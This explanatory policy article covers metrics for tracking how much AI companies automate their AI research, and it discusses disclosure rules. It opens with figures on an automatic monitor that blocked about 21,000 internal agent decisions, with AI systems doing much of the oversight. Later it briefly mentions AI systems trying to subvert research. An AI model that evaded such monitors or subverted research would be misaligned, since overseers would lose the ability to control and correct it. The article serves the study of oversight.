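In August, according to Anthropic figures reported by Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system flagged one or two work records in every thousand for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Oversight of the agents therefore depends heavily on other AI systems, which no measure of the pace of progress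 would reveal. These figures don't show that oversight failed, because most decisions are presumably trivial and staff also check agents' work in other ways.

A breakdown by task is more useful than the total. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code for running finished models, so people are more likely to remain a bottleneck in writing that code. A breakdown can also compare safety research with work on capabilities. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research may be harder to speed up, because success is harder to measure. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research, but about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. These estimates, which Anthropic calls conservative, suggest that its agents weren't neglecting safety compared with the rest of the company, though compute is an imperfect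 measure of effort.

Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding precautions, and the share could serve as one of those thresholds. For instance, once AI leads a quarter of some kind of research, a company could be required to publish who reviews that work and how often the reviewers find serious mistakes. A false alarm would then do little harm, so an imprecise trigger would be acceptable.

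### What else companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, since each has its own weaknesses. These are five of them:

| Metric | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | People move from doing research to directing and checking AI | Software misses time spent thinking away from a screen |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replace labour | Bigger training runs also raise it |
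| Trials of people alone, AI alone, and both together | Whether people still improve the results | The answer depends on the tasks and the participants' skill |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether review keeps up | Reviewers may miss defects or disagree about what counts as one |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where AI can act alone | Actual practice may differ from the rules |

Time records come closest to measuring the share of baseline hours. An AI program would sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. This is feasible but raises privacy concerns. Showing how many hours AI had saved on a task would also require records from before the task was automated.

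The share of spending that goes to compute, which economists call the capital share, is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other costs, a capital share of 80%. If it then spends another $10 billion on larger training runs, the share rises to 90% without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of compute showing how much goes to running AI systems that do research.

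Trials are ambiguous in a similar way. If people and AI together do better than AI alone, people still add something, but they may have done a different part of the work rather than overseen the AI.

Defect rates can be compared over time only if the amount of review stays constant. If the measured defect rate in AI-written code falls from 5% to 2%, the code may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. Having people check a random sample equally thoroughly every month would show which had happened. A rising defect rate would be especially worrying if the company also relied more on AI for decisions such as launching training runs.

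Most of these metrics would confirm automation only after it had happened. Tests of what AI can do give earlier warning, but they are a less reliable guide to how much a company will automate.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would show how strong the feedback loop is. Their main requests are for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances. AI's share of advances would be another automated share, and it would overstate AI's contribution if agents mostly found easy improvements that people would soon have found anyway.

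The spending figures may be the most valuable, because the return to research depends on how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues measure that growth as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose that in a year staff doubles, experiment compute triples, and compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold. To calculate the return, suppose also that efficiency triples. These figures and the spending shares in the table are invented.

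| Staff | Experiments | Running AI researchers | Growth of research effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.0 times | 1.0 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 3.8 times | 0.82 |

The lower return would raise the threshold for a self-sustaining loop from about 15% more research effort per index point to about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the spending share that causes this difference. They also ask for data on training compute since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and a price index for research inputs, which is needed because chips get cheaper while wages do not.

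### Would better data settle the disagreement?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. Toner and colleagues report that new data might not resolve the participants' disagreement about how fast AI will progress, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limitation, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest, while the other side replies that companies automated the easiest tasks first.

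The workshop report describes four ways automation could proceed. AI's contribution could compound into an explosion. It could grow but produce too little progress to keep compounding, so the process fizzles out. A few tasks that AI can't do could hold back everything else, as in Amdahl's law. Or people could keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie. The automated share of the original tasks could rise in all four cases, so a rising share alone doesn't show which one is happening.

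Some of the proposed metrics could distinguish these scenarios better than the automated share does. Under Amdahl's law, time records should show researchers concentrating on the same few tasks year after year. With an expanding pie, new categories of work should keep appearing. If the process fizzles out, research effort should keep growing while efficiency improves more slowly. These data could show which scenario has occurred so far, but not what comes next, because a bottleneck that hasn't appeared may not exist or may not have started to matter yet.

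METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial test of the workshop's finding. After METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward by one to three years. Tadepalli accepted the acceleration but attributed more than half of it to causes other than AI. The new data brought them closer to agreement on whether progress had sped up, but not on why. Evidence would be harder to explain away if both sides recorded their predictions beforehand, such as how much faster models should improve once AI leads half of the research.

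Governments can act before forecasters agree. Workshop participants with very different forecasts broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that this possibility justified preparing now. Routine disclosure is one of the easier ways to prepare.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting?

Nearly all the evidence on the automated share now comes from companies that choose what to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But Toner and colleagues found that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice revealed much about how far companies had automated their research. European rules also may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

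OpenAI has called for mandatory reporting, which would make it harder for companies to publish only flattering figures and would keep any company from being the only one that reports honestly. Toner and colleagues also see disadvantages. Some participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and that legal duties could give company lawyers more control over what staff disclose. A law could also set a fixed list of metrics that soon goes out of date.

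Companies could limit these drawbacks by reporting general figures to the public and sensitive details to the government. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of how companies divide their compute, what share of research spending goes to compute, how they use AI in major decisions, and when AI systems try to subvert research. Governments could publish totals for the industry. Confidential reporting is well suited to this problem because some of the most informative figures are also among the most commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

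Companies would still collect most of the figures, so keeping them confidential wouldn't make them accurate. Outside auditors could run surveys and check samples of the underlying records, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help staff report misleading figures. Companies should also have to publish their definitions and recalculate earlier figures whenever those definitions change. Otherwise a regulator could mistake the effect of a new task list for a change in how much of the research AI does.
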